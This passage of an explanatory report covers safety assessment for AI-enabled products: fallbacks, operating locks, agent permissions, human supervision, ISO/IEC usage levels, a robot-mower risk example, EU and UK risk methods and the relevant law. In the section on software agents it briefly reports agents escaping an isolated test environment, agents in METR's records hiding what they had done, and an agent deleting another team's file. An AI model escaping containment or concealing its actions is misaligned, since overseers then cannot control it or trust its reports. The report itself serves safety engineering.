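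ISO/IEC accepts a backup that performs worse than the AI or just turns off the power, as well as one that does the AI's whole job. Simple software can stop a motor, for example, even if it can't recognise a child. Adelard doubts that a conventional backup will often be available, because a maker that could do the job with simple software would not have used AI, but this is true only of a backup that has to do the whole job.

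When the AI produces a plan rather than an immediate movement, the product can check the plan before carrying it out. Adelard suggests running it on a digital twin, a simulation of the real system. A robot arm's software could, for example, reject any path that passes too close to the operator's chair. Even a high failure rate may then be acceptable, because rejecting a plan delays the work but doesn't injure anyone. This requires a simulation that matches the real workplace, including the current position of the chair.

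### When stopping is itself dangerous

The fallback for a gate or a vacuum cleaner can be to stop, but stopping other products may create a new hazard. A car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind, and a drone that turns off its motors falls. The designer has to find a safer state for each situation and show that the product can reach it from wherever the failure occurs.

One way to limit the harm is for the product to switch to a simpler function when its AI fails. If the AI in a smart thermostat fails on a freezing night, an ordinary temperature switch can keep the home at 18°C. The heating will be less efficient, but it will still protect a frail resident from the cold. A pump that adjusts a medicine to the patient's readings could return to a fixed rate chosen by a doctor, if that rate is safe for as long as help might take to arrive.

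Another solution is a short manoeuvre that ends in a stop. A car might slow down, turn on its hazard lights and pull onto the hard shoulder. It needs working brakes, steering, power and some view of the road to do this, so the fallback must not depend on the part that has just failed. If the only camera fails, the car needs another sensor or a recent enough record of its surroundings to finish the manoeuvre.

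Frequent fallbacks can also create risk. The IET warns that AI may increase how often a safety system has to respond, which gives the safety system more chances to respond wrongly. An emergency stop that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about once in 1,000 years if it is used once a year, but about once in 20 years if it is used 50 times a year. Every stop also leaves the product in an unusual state from which someone has to restart it.

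### Locks that enforce the operating limits

Instructions tell the owner where the AI is meant to work, while a lock prevents the product from working anywhere else. For example, a geofence uses a vehicle's location to keep it inside an approved area, and an interlock can keep a machine from starting while a door is open.

The lock needs a condition the product can measure. Adelard notes that a requirement such as "suitable lighting" may be too complex to check automatically, so the maker may have to choose narrower operating limits that the product can enforce. For example, a minimum reading on a light sensor would exclude some images the model could handle, but an engineer can easily test this limit. Sometimes it is simpler to change the surroundings. A factory can install lamps to keep the light bright enough for the camera, and a sensor to stop the machine if a lamp fails.

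A lock also has to handle conditions that change during use. If fog arrives while a car is on the road, for example, the car needs a fallback as well as a lock.

### Whether safe limits leave a useful product

Limits strict enough to guarantee safety may remove the reason for using AI. ISO/IEC acknowledges that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it just mimics the limiter. Similarly, Adelard says that allowing only inputs the maker has already tested would lose much of the model's ability to handle new ones. In the robot example, a checker that always requires 3.6 metres of clear space would make the robot useless in a busy warehouse.

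A designer can let the limit vary with the situation. At 0.5 metres per second, the same robot stops within about 0.2 metres while the approaching person covers another 0.8 metres, so the checker needs only about 1 metre between them. The robot can therefore move slowly near people and quickly in empty aisles. The designer can also limit only the dangerous output. A mower's AI can choose any route across the lawn if the product reliably stops the blade near people.

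Designers can give the AI more freedom when people are physically separated from the machine it controls. IET gives the example of machinery behind guards, where an occasional wrong decision may matter little compared with the benefits. A robot in a closed cell can move at full speed because nobody is inside.

These measures don't work for every product. Adelard, writing for a nuclear regulator, expects fully autonomous AI to remain limited to uses without safety significance, or to places where external constraints limit what it can do, unless assurance methods improve significantly. Driverless taxis already go further. A geofence doesn't stop a taxi from hitting someone inside the approved area, so the taxi's maker also has to show that its driving is safe enough. A product isn't ready for sale if it can't do its job within safe limits and its maker can't show that it is safe enough without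 them.

### Permissions, confirmation and undo for software agents

The maker of a software agent can limit harm by restricting what the agent can do. For example, an agent that sorts invoices needs to read one folder but doesn't need to delete files or make payments. The access rights of the agent's account should enforce these limits, because a model may not follow a written instruction to leave other folders alone. Technical barriers also need testing, because they can fail, as they did when the OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated test environment.

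Narrow permissions are especially important for agents because nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Adelard expects monitoring of such systems to detect an unsafe state only after the system has entered it. Narrow permissions can prevent some unsafe states from occurring, for example by leaving an agent unable to make payments.

A limit on each purchase, like a limit on each dose, doesn't limit the total. An agent capped at $100 per purchase can still spend $5,000 on 50 purchases, so it also needs a cap on total spending.

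Confirmation means the agent has to wait for a person's approval before acting. It works best when limited to a few actions that are serious or hard to reverse, because a user who has to approve 200 steps a day will soon click without reading. The request should come from ordinary software and show the real recipient, amount or file names, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

Being able to undo an AI's actions reduces the harm from errors that nobody stopped. In Gray Swan's test, an agent's deletion of another team's 9,100 MB file would have done much less harm if the file store had kept deleted files for 30 days. Similarly, an email program can wait ten minutes before sending an agent's messages, so that someone can cancel them. But some actions, such as publishing a password, can't be reversed, and undo helps only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Some agents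 in METR's records hid what they had done, which would have made people less likely to notice in time.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measures that could support a safety analysis of agents, including the rate of unsafe actions, the use of confirmation before actions, and interruptibility, which is roughly how well a person can stop the agent during a task. A tester could measure interruptibility by sending a stop command at random moments in 100 runs and counting the actions that follow. The tester should also check what state the agent leaves things in, because an agent that stops after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer without a flight.

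### People as a safeguard

Adelard distinguishes three kinds of human supervision, in which a person starts every task, approves the AI's main decisions, or watches and intervenes when necessary. It warns that approving each decision may not suit systems that decide quickly or process large amounts of data.

The first check is whether the person has enough time to react. Pai's aviation example allows a pilot 3 seconds to react to a warning. A car at 130 km/h would travel about 108 metres in that time, before it starts to brake. The 3 seconds are also a design assumption about a trained pilot at the controls, and a driver who is reading a message may take longer.

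People are more useful when danger builds up slowly. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe an AI system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leak rate from the first sensor readings, and a second forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see a map of the expected concentrations, with the uncertainty of each forecast, and may have time to act before the gas can ignite. If they don't act, an independent conventional system shuts down the refuelling. Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on recorded hydrogen releases in a channel, so their results show how accurate the forecasts are, but not how well operators respond to them.

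An assessor should ask for response times from ordinary users who were not expecting a failure, and look at the slow responses as well as the average. Suppose users have 4 seconds to intervene and take 2.5 seconds on average, but one in ten needs more than 4. Supervision then fails at least 10% of the time, even though the average response time is within the limit.

Over-trust is harder to measure. According to Adelard, people may keep trusting an AI because it performed well in the past, even after drift has made it less reliable. They may also judge it by easy cases and then rely on it in hard ones. Operators can also trust a system too little after seeing it fail early on at a task that looks simple.

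The maker can test supervisors by inserting known errors into their normal work, with safeguards to prevent real harm. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 errors, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be as high as 28% (the upper 95% bound). The maker should repeat the test after a few months, when the novelty has worn off.

The handover problem arises when the AI gives control back to a person. This tends to happen in the situations that are hardest for the AI, and the person may have had little recent practice and may not know what has just happened. Adelard lists several steps people go through in handling an error, from first suspecting that something is wrong, through confirming and explaining the error, to controlling it. If the product can injure someone within seconds, the user has no time to explain the error before acting. An emergency stop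 button lets the user control the danger without first working out what went wrong.

A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, which allowed the car to do something dangerous. It is safer if a person can stop the product at any time but can't cancel an independent limit with a single answer. A maker that relies on remote assistants also has to measure how often they are wrong, because one incident doesn't show that.

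### How ISO/IEC grades AI by its role

The amount of evidence an AI component needs depends partly on how much the product's safety relies on it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains a classification scheme whose first scale, the usage level, describes the AI's role. The examples in this table are for a motorised gate.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model that stops the gate |
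| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model that reports wear in the brake |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates the rule for stopping the gate |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model that chooses when the gate closes, and so how often someone is in the way |
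| D | Is outside the safety function, and separation keeps it from having any effect | A model that reads number plates for a visitor log |

The second scale, the technology class, describes how well engineers can check the AI. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component under existing functional safety standards. A Class II component also needs other methods. For Class III, no known methods were sufficient when ISO/IEC published the report in 2024. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, but ISO/IEC considers deep learning models more likely to be Class II or III.

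There is no recognised way to use a Class III model in a safety function, but the same model can be used at level D with existing safety concepts. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning during use. This gives makers a good reason to keep AI out of the safety function, but it also tempts them to claim level D too easily.

Flehmig and colleagues assign the hydrogen system to level D because its emergency shutdown works without the AI. But level C seems a better fit, because the AI is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could both make the AI's forecast look harmless and prevent the shutdown, even though the two controllers are separate.

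TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives only guidance, but ISO/IEC's planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, says that Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are meant to use it with existing functional safety standards.

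IET expected ISO/IEC TS 22440 to be published in 2026. In June, Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026), which announced a webinar by a member of the drafting group, warned that the content could still change. In October, Flehmig and colleagues listed the specification as a committee draft. A maker that claims to follow TS 22440 should therefore state which draft it used, and an assessor should check whether a final version has been published.

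### The mower's safeguards

The calculation for the fictional mower shows how much these measures can achieve, and how easily an assessor can overestimate them. All of its numbers are invented. The maker expects a mower to encounter a child 5 times in its life. The person detector misses 2.9% of encounters, counting both daylight and dusk. When it misses, the bump stop and the guard together fail to prevent an injury 1% of the time. The expected number of injuries per mower is

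5 × 0.029 × 0.01 = 0.00145,

or about one injury for every 690 mowers.

Without the detector, every encounter would depend on the bump stop and the guard, and the expected number of injuries per mower would be 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, or one injury for every 20 mowers. The detector reduces expected injuries by a factor of about 34. It belongs at usage level A1, because the maker can't claim that it is a convenience outside the safety function unless the maker could accept one injury per 20 mowers.

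The maker then adds a lock that uses a light sensor to prevent mowing at dusk. The lock fails 5% of the time, so the mower still runs in one of every 20 dusk encounters that would otherwise have occurred. Nine encounters in ten happen in daylight, where the detector misses 1%. The rest happen at dusk, where it misses 20%. Per original encounter, the chance of a miss is now

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% × 20% = 0.9% + 0.1% = 1.0%.

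The expected number of injuries falls to 5 × 0.010 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per mower, or one for every 2,000 mowers. The maker has cut the risk by almost two-thirds without changing the model. A perfect lock would reduce the risk only a little more, because nine-tenths of the remaining misses happen in daylight.

How the lock fails also matters. Mud on the light sensor makes the garden seem darker, so the mower stays parked, which is annoying but safe. A bright lamp beside the charging station can make the garden seem light enough for the mower to start in the dark, so the maker should test for lamps in particular.

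Multiplying by 1% assumes that the bump stop and the guard fail no more often when the detector misses a child than at other times. Mud can make this assumption false. Suppose that mud on the lens causes 10% of the misses, and that the same mud always jams the bump stop. Suppose also, as a worst case, that the guard alone never prevents the injury. The total number of misses stays at 5 × 0.010 = 0.05 per mower, but they now fall into two groups:

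| Cause of the miss | Misses per mower | Chance of injury | Injuries per mower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 0.005 | 100% | 0.005 |
| Anything else | 0.045 | 1% | 0.00045 |
| Total | 0.05 | | about 0.0055 |

The result is about one injury for every 180 mowers, 11 times as many as in the calculation that ignored mud. This is a common-cause failure, because the mud defeats two safeguards at once. More than 90% of the expected injuries come from 10% of the misses.

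In general, let m be the number of misses per mower, q the chance that the remaining safeguards fail independently, and β the share of misses whose cause also defeats those safeguards. Then

injuries per mower = m · [β + (1 − β) · q].

With q at 1%, a β of only 1% almost doubles the result. A small shared weakness raises the result by a larger factor when the safeguards' estimated q is lower.

The maker therefore has to show that the safeguards are independent, and testing alone would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that the bump stop fails in fewer than 1% of misses, the maker would need to observe about 300 independent misses in which the bump stop worked every time. At a miss rate of 1%, this would take about 30,000 encounters.

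Looking for shared causes first is more practical. Engineers can review everything that affects both the detector and the bump stop, such as dirt, power, wiring, software and the position of the child. If both send their signals through the same computer, one crash can disable them together. Wiring the bump stop directly to the motor's power supply removes that cause. A sealed switch keeps out mud, and the mower can test the switch against its charging station before each run. That test would not detect mud that jams the switch during the run, so the maker should also run the mower on wet, muddy ground and check the camera and the bump stop together.

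Adding a second AI model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. ISO/IEC recommends diversity between redundant models, such as different development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Two models trained by different teams would both still miss the child if they used the same muddy camera. A radar sensor might detect the child through the mud, but the maker would have to test it with small children, including one lying in the grass, where the bump stop may not work well either.

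## Judging the AI's risks together with the product's other risks

A maker that expects one injured child per 2,000 mowers can't tell from that figure alone whether to work next on the person detector, the blade or the battery. The possible injuries differ in severity as well as probability, so the assessor needs a common scale to compare them. Public authorities that check products on sale have official methods for scoring these risks. The European and British methods share a scale but treat products with several hazards differently, and both suit AI less well than they suit simple mechanical defects such as a loose kettle handle.

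### The Safety Gate method

Safety Gate is the EU's alert system for dangerous products. When a national authority reports a product, it rates the product's risk using the method in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173*, which has applied since 13 December 2024. This method continues the one in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417*, whose worked examples are still useful.

The authority first describes a harm scenario, the chain of events that leads from a defect or dangerous situation, through an accident or other adverse effect, to the harm. The authority starts with an intended user and a foreseeable use, and may divide the chain into up to five steps. It then assigns each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. In one of the 2019 examples, the head of a weak hammer breaks during its lifetime (1/10), a piece hits the user (1/10), it strikes the user's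 head (1/3), and it enters an eye (1/20). The overall probability is 1 in 6,000.

Next, the authority rates the severity of the harm:

| Severity | Harm to health |
|---|---|
| 1, minor | First aid is usually enough, and the person normally recovers completely. |
| 2, moderate | The person may need to visit a hospital but generally not stay there, and recovers more or less fully within six months. |
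| 3, severe | The person normally needs a hospital stay, and the harm affects functioning for more than six months or permanently. |
| 4, life-threatening | The harm is or could be fatal, affects reproduction or offspring, or causes more than about 10% disability. |

Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
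|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1/2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1/10 to 1/2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1/100 to 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1/1,000,000 to 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
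| Under 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Losing the sight of one eye is a severity-3 injury, so the hammer's risk is high. If a product has several harm scenarios, the authority rates each one and uses the highest level.

The authority may presume a serious risk without any calculation if, for example, an electrical product has defective components that can cause a shock or a fire. It may also do so if harm of severity 3 or 4 is probable and users cannot reasonably be expected to guard against it. This second case could include many AI hazards, since a toddler can't guard against a mower and the parents can't tell when its detector will fail. But the regulation does not define "probable", so a maker could dispute the presumption.

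The method helps authorities decide how urgent a problem is, but it doesn't set a design target. The 2019 guidelines told manufacturers not to use it "just to avoid serious risks". A manufacturer can use the table to compare hazards, but a medium rating doesn't prove that the product is safe enough to sell.

### What PRISM adds

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), Britain's product safety regulator, wrote its own method after the UK left the EU. Its *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024) has the same four severity levels and the same risk table for a single item. It is also meant for authorities, not for makers assessing a product before sale, and it doesn't cover medical devices.

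PRISM then adjusts the level for the number of items in use across the UK:

| Items in use | Low for one item | Medium for one item | High for one item | Serious for one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 500,000 to 1 million | Medium | High | Serious | Serious |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | Medium | High | High | Serious |
| Under 100,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |

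The EU method does not use the number of units sold to set the risk level. Under the 2019 guidelines, a large number was instead a reason to act faster. Both approaches account for the fact that a hazard too rare to worry one owner can still injure many people. For AI, the assessor should count every product that runs the same model. If a supplier sells one camera model to six brands with 200,000 products each, a brand that counts only its own products, rather than all 1.2 million, will use the wrong row of the table. OPSS gives similar advice about identical products that different sellers sell under their own names.

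The assessor also rates the uncertainty of the result as low, medium or high. In a separate evaluation step, the assessor then considers what that uncertainty means for the decision and judges whether the public would tolerate the risk. Serious and high risks are normally intolerable, medium ones are likely to be, and low ones are usually tolerable. Even a low risk may be intolerable if it threatens children or bystanders, or if people cannot control it.

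### The highest risk or all of them

The 2019 guidelines gave several reasons for not adding risks together. Each probability band is ten times higher than the one below, so it takes many similar scenarios to reach the next band. The estimates often overstate the risk to be safe, and adding them would also add up the overstatements. An assessor could also invent hundreds of scenarios, and the total would then depend on how many the assessor thought of.

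PRISM normally uses the highest risk too, but it lets the assessor add the probabilities of independent hazards with the same severity. In its example, a power tool has a missing guard and poor electrical insulation. If the two defects cause severity-3 injuries with probabilities of 1/2,000 and 1/3,000, the total is about 0.8 in 1,000 and the risk stays high. If each probability is 1/1,500, the total is about 1.3 in 1,000 and the risk rises to serious. The newest version of the toolkit can do this calculation, which the older spreadsheet could not, according to OPSS's *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)*, the web page that accompanies the guide.

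When hazards differ in severity, the assessor can add "plus" to the highest level. A tool with one high and one medium risk is then rated "high risk plus". A colleague can see from the label that there is more than one problem, but not how much the other hazards contribute.

The European objection about invented scenarios is right when scenarios overlap, because adding them counts the same accident twice, but it is weaker when they are distinct. The highest-risk rule has the opposite flaw, because an assessor can lower the result by dividing a hazard into smaller pieces. For example, before the mower's maker added the light-sensor lock, there were 0.00145 injuries per mower, which is a serious risk at severity 3. If the assessor splits "misses a child" into ten equally likely situations, such as a child behind a chair or a child in a green coat, each has a probability of 0.000145. The risk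 of each scenario is then only high, so the mower's overall risk is also rated high, although it injures as many children as before.

This is especially tempting with AI, because there is no natural way to divide a learned model's errors into separate failures. The assessor should divide a failure by condition to find its causes, then add the parts back together before looking up the risk level. The parts can be added even if they share a cause, because the total expected number of injuries is always the sum of the expected numbers for each part.

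### Where the methods fit AI badly

EU law clearly covers psychological harm. In its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), the European Commission explains that safety includes mental health, and that a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. It also counts chatbots as products. A depression that keeps someone from working for eight months would fit severity 3. Under PRISM, psychological harm is a form of ill health, but assessors normally leave it out of the harm scenarios and mention it only in the evaluation. PRISM's examples all begin with a physical danger, such as a house fire or a choking child. An assessor may therefore have no scenario to score for a chatbot that harms people only through conversation.

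The probability is even harder to establish than the severity, because depression has many causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2.2% of a chatbot's users develop a lasting depression, compared with 2.0% of similar people who don't use it. If the chatbot causes the difference, it harms 1 user in 500, which is a serious risk at severity 3. But a study would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

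**Slow harm.** Harm scenarios work best for events that happen at a particular moment. Headphones whose AI sets the volume slightly too high may damage someone's hearing over five years without any accident. The 2019 guidelines describe a better approach for chemicals, in which the assessor compares a person's estimated exposure with a level that causes no harm. This could work for sound, because researchers know roughly how much noise damages hearing, but nobody knows how much conversation with a chatbot is safe.

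**Changing behaviour.** Both methods use the probability of harm over the product's whole life, but a model may change many times in that period. An assessor can rate each version as if it would stay in use for the rest of the product's life. PRISM's advice on testing also needs adapting. It warns that one tested sample may not represent a whole batch, and describes a glue that failed only in products made on cold days. Copies of a model don't vary in this way, so testing the software on one unit gives better evidence about the other units than testing one glued joint gives about other joints. The same software test is much weaker evidence about how the next version will behave.

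**Uncertain probabilities.** Because the probability bands are wide, the risk level can stay the same even when the probability is very uncertain. In one of the 2019 examples, a candle containing seeds may set fire to a room and poison people with smoke. The estimated probability is 0.00675, and the risk stays serious even if one of the steps leading to the injury is 50 times less likely than assumed. An AI product near the edge of a band is harder to rate, because a few extra errors in a test can change its risk level. OPSS expects high uncertainty for novel products and asks assessors to check whether other plausible values would change the result.

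The precautionary principle sometimes lets an authority act before the evidence is complete. PRISM requires that the harm could be significant and that nobody can resolve the uncertainty within a reasonable time. Many doubts about AI don't meet the second condition, because tests could resolve them in time. For example, if two weeks of tests with dummies would give a usable miss rate, the assessor should ask for the tests.

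Multiplying the steps' probabilities is also correct only if each one is estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. The mower calculation that ignored mud did not meet this condition.

**Protective functions.** The usual calculation makes a defective safety device look less dangerous if people rarely need it. Suppose a pool alarm uses AI to recognise a drowning child. The chance that a child falls in unnoticed during the alarm's life is 1 in 10,000, the AI misses 10% of such falls, and half of the missed children die. The overall probability of a death is 1 in 200,000, which at severity 4 is only a medium risk. OPSS suggests also calculating the risk from after the emergency has begun, which here means after the child has fallen in. The probability is then 1 in 20 and the risk is serious. Medium remains the official level, but the second result helps to judge whether people would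 tolerate the defect, and most buyers of a pool alarm would not.

### The mower's result

The assessor can now put all the mower's hazards in one table. As before, the probabilities are invented.

| Scenario | Probability per mower | Severity | Risk level | Expected events in 100,000 mowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed child, no light lock | 0.00145 | 3 | Serious | 145 |
| Missed child, with light lock | 0.0005 | 3 | High | 50 |
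| Missed child, with light lock, if mud also defeats the bump stop and the guard | 0.0055 | 3 | Serious | 550 |
| Blade contact while cleaning | 0.0002 | 3 | High | 20 |
| Battery fire | 0.00002 | 4 | High | 2 |

If the maker has removed the mud problem, the mower has three high risks. Under the EU method, its overall level is high. Under PRISM, the assessor can add the figures for the two severity-3 hazards to get 0.0007, which is still high. The assessor can also mark the result "high risk plus" because of the battery. If all 100,000 mowers were in the UK, the level would stay the same, but with more than 500,000 mowers there, it would become serious.

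The hazards share a rating but differ greatly. The maker can expect 50 injured children, 20 injured owners and 2 fires. The fires are rare, but one could kill a family, so the maker can't decide what to fix first from the numbers alone. Cost also matters, because a switch that cuts the power when someone tilts the mower might prevent most of the 20 blade injuries for very little money. The maker has no reason to postpone the switch until the detector is better.

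The high rating for the missed child is also fragile. The easiest way to see this is to work backwards from the boundary at 1 in 1,000, as OPSS suggests. Any one of these changes would make the risk serious:

- The detector misses more than about 2.1% of children in daylight, instead of 1%. The maker's 500 daylight trials, with 5 misses, can barely rule this out.
- A mower encounters a child more than 10 times in its life, instead of 5.
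- More than about 1% of the misses have a cause that also defeats the bump stop and the guard.
- More than one in five of the injuries is life-threatening, which would put over 1 in 10,000 mowers in the severity-4 column.

The last two deserve the most attention because the maker has no good data on them. An assessor who must choose a single rating now should treat the risk as serious until the maker has tested the camera and the bump stop together in mud and examined what injuries the blade could cause to a small child.

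A software update can undo the result without any change to the machine. Suppose a new model misses 5% of children in daylight. The chance of a miss per original encounter becomes

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 5% × 20% = 4.5% + 0.1% = 4.6%,

and the expected injuries rise to 5 × 0.046 × 0.01 = 0.0023 per mower. In 100,000 mowers, the 50 injured children become 230. A bad batch of batteries would affect only the mowers that contain them, whereas the update reaches every garden at once.

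The figure of 230 applies only if the mowers run the bad model for their whole lives. If a mower lasts ten seasons of six months, the extra 180 injuries amount to 3 per month of mowing. The harm therefore depends heavily on how soon the maker notices the bad model.

### When is a risk acceptable?

A fixed threshold is the simplest test of acceptability. A maker might refuse to sell anything with a high or serious risk, which for the mower would mean cutting injuries to children at least fivefold. The rule is easy to check, but it treats all products alike. OPSS acknowledges that even ladders and trampolines that meet every legal requirement can carry a substantial risk. The 2019 guidelines allowed more risk from a chainsaw than from a toy, because a chainsaw can't work without a dangerous chain.

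Another test is to compare the product with the one it replaces. OPSS allows such comparisons but warns that comparable data are often hard to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary mowers cause 150 severity-3 injuries per 100,000 machines. The robot mower causes 70 (50 children and 20 owners), so it looks like a clear improvement. With the bad update, it causes 250 and is worse than the ordinary mower.

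The comparison also leaves out who gets hurt. Most people injured by ordinary mowers may be adults who chose to use them, while most of the robot's victims are children who made no such choice. A parent could reasonably reject the robot even though it causes fewer than half as many injuries.

Finally, the assessor can weigh a product's benefits against its harms. The time a robot mower saves does little to justify the risk of injuring a child. The justification is much stronger when the AI itself prevents injuries, and driverless taxis are the best-studied example.

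### The evidence from Waymo's crash rates

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared the crash rates of its driverless cars and human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took the human rates from police-reported crashes in the same areas and excluded freeways. They also adjusted the figures for the places where Waymo's cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

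The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, 92% fewer with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The 85% figure is based on only a few crashes, so the true reduction could be noticeably smaller or larger. The results for less severe injuries are more certain, and the differences are too big for small errors in the adjustments to explain.

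The choice of comparison is open to more criticism. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars without automatic braking. It is fair for measuring the effect of replacing average traffic, but a sober taxi driver in a new car would be a stricter benchmark. The study also comes from Waymo, which sells the service, but Waymo has to report many of its crashes to the regulator, so outsiders can check part of the data.

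The study can't show much about deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by the research organisation RAND, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. At the rate they used for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, so even driving that distance without a death would be weak evidence.

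The data also end in January 2025. They include neither the software that drove past stopped school buses later that year nor the freeway driving that led to a recall in 2026. An average over many versions and streets is good evidence about the service as it was, but it doesn't show how safe the service will be with a new version or on a new type of road.

Even a correct average may not settle whether the cars are acceptable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue that safety involves more than reducing total harm. For example, a car could reduce the total and still shift risk onto vulnerable road users, or drive in a way that would count as negligent for a person, such as passing a stopped school bus.

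The opposing argument is also strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over the same distance human drivers would seriously injure 100 people and driverless cars would seriously injure 15, including 5 in ways no human driver would. Banning the cars because of those 5 injuries would result in 85 more people being seriously injured.

But a ban is rarely the only alternative. The maker can usually keep most of the benefit by correcting the fault, or by keeping the cars away from the situation until it has. A good average therefore justifies keeping the service on the road, but the maker should still deal with any known fault. PRISM supports this, since it treats rare but severe risks as less tolerable when there is a clear way to reduce them.

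### What the law requires before sale

In the EU, the law that applies depends on the product. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, covers consumer products and fills gaps left by more specific laws. For example, according to the Commission's guidelines, it can cover self-learning functions in household electrical devices if the older electrical rules don't. A product is safe under the regulation if normal or reasonably foreseeable use involves no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with that use and with a high level of protection. The maker has to assess the product's risks to meet this requirement.

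Article 6, as quoted by the legal news site Mondaq, requires the assessment to consider, among other things, a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where its nature requires this, and protection against outside interference that could affect safety. An assessment that covers only the product as sold is therefore incomplete.

Article 9 of the AI Act sets more detailed duties for high-risk AI systems. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site about the Act, the provider must estimate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any risks that appear in data collected after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. Choosing the threshold first is useful because a provider who has already seen a 2.9% miss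 rate may be tempted to decide that 3% is good enough. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

Unlike the Safety Gate method, Article 9 requires the provider to judge that both the remaining risk of each hazard and the overall remaining risk of the system are acceptable. Several hazards that each seem tolerable may together pose too much risk.

A provider that already has to manage risks under another EU law may combine that procedure with the AI Act's risk management. Combining them is better for safety as well as cost, because separate teams could each overlook a hazard such as the owner turning the mower over after too many false stops. The combined list of risks must be wider than Article 9's, which covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

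Machinery follows a different route since July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took most of the AI Act's direct requirements away from it. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the law. The main dates are now:

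| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining AI and product risk management |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the latest date for the equivalent machinery rules |

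*The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, from the testing company Intertek, stresses that the January 2027 date for machinery has not moved. The mower's maker therefore can't wait for the AI rules. The Machinery Regulation already requires it to assess foreseeable hazards, including those from behaviour that evolves after sale.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery without AI-specific safeguards for two years. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. The criticism is partly right, because until the new rules arrive, machinery makers have general safety duties but few detailed ones for matters such as training data. But makers of other regulated products are in a similar position, since their AI Act duties also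 begin in August 2028.

Some older designs are also exempt from the new duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, a maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. A maker could face a costly dispute over whether a retrained detector counts as such a change, so it should record what each update alters.

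Britain still applies its General Product Safety Regulations of 2005 to most consumer goods. They also define a safe product as one with no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, and they set no numerical limit. A product is not dangerous under these rules just because a safer one is available, but OPSS expects an assessor to take notice if a product injures people much more often than others of its type.

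The United States has no general law that makes manufacturers of ordinary consumer goods submit a risk assessment before sale. Rules differ by sector. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, while the FDA reviews many medical devices before they reach the market. The maker of a robot mower could therefore start selling it there without showing any authority how often the mower's camera fails to detect a child.

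## Monitoring, reporting and correcting after sale

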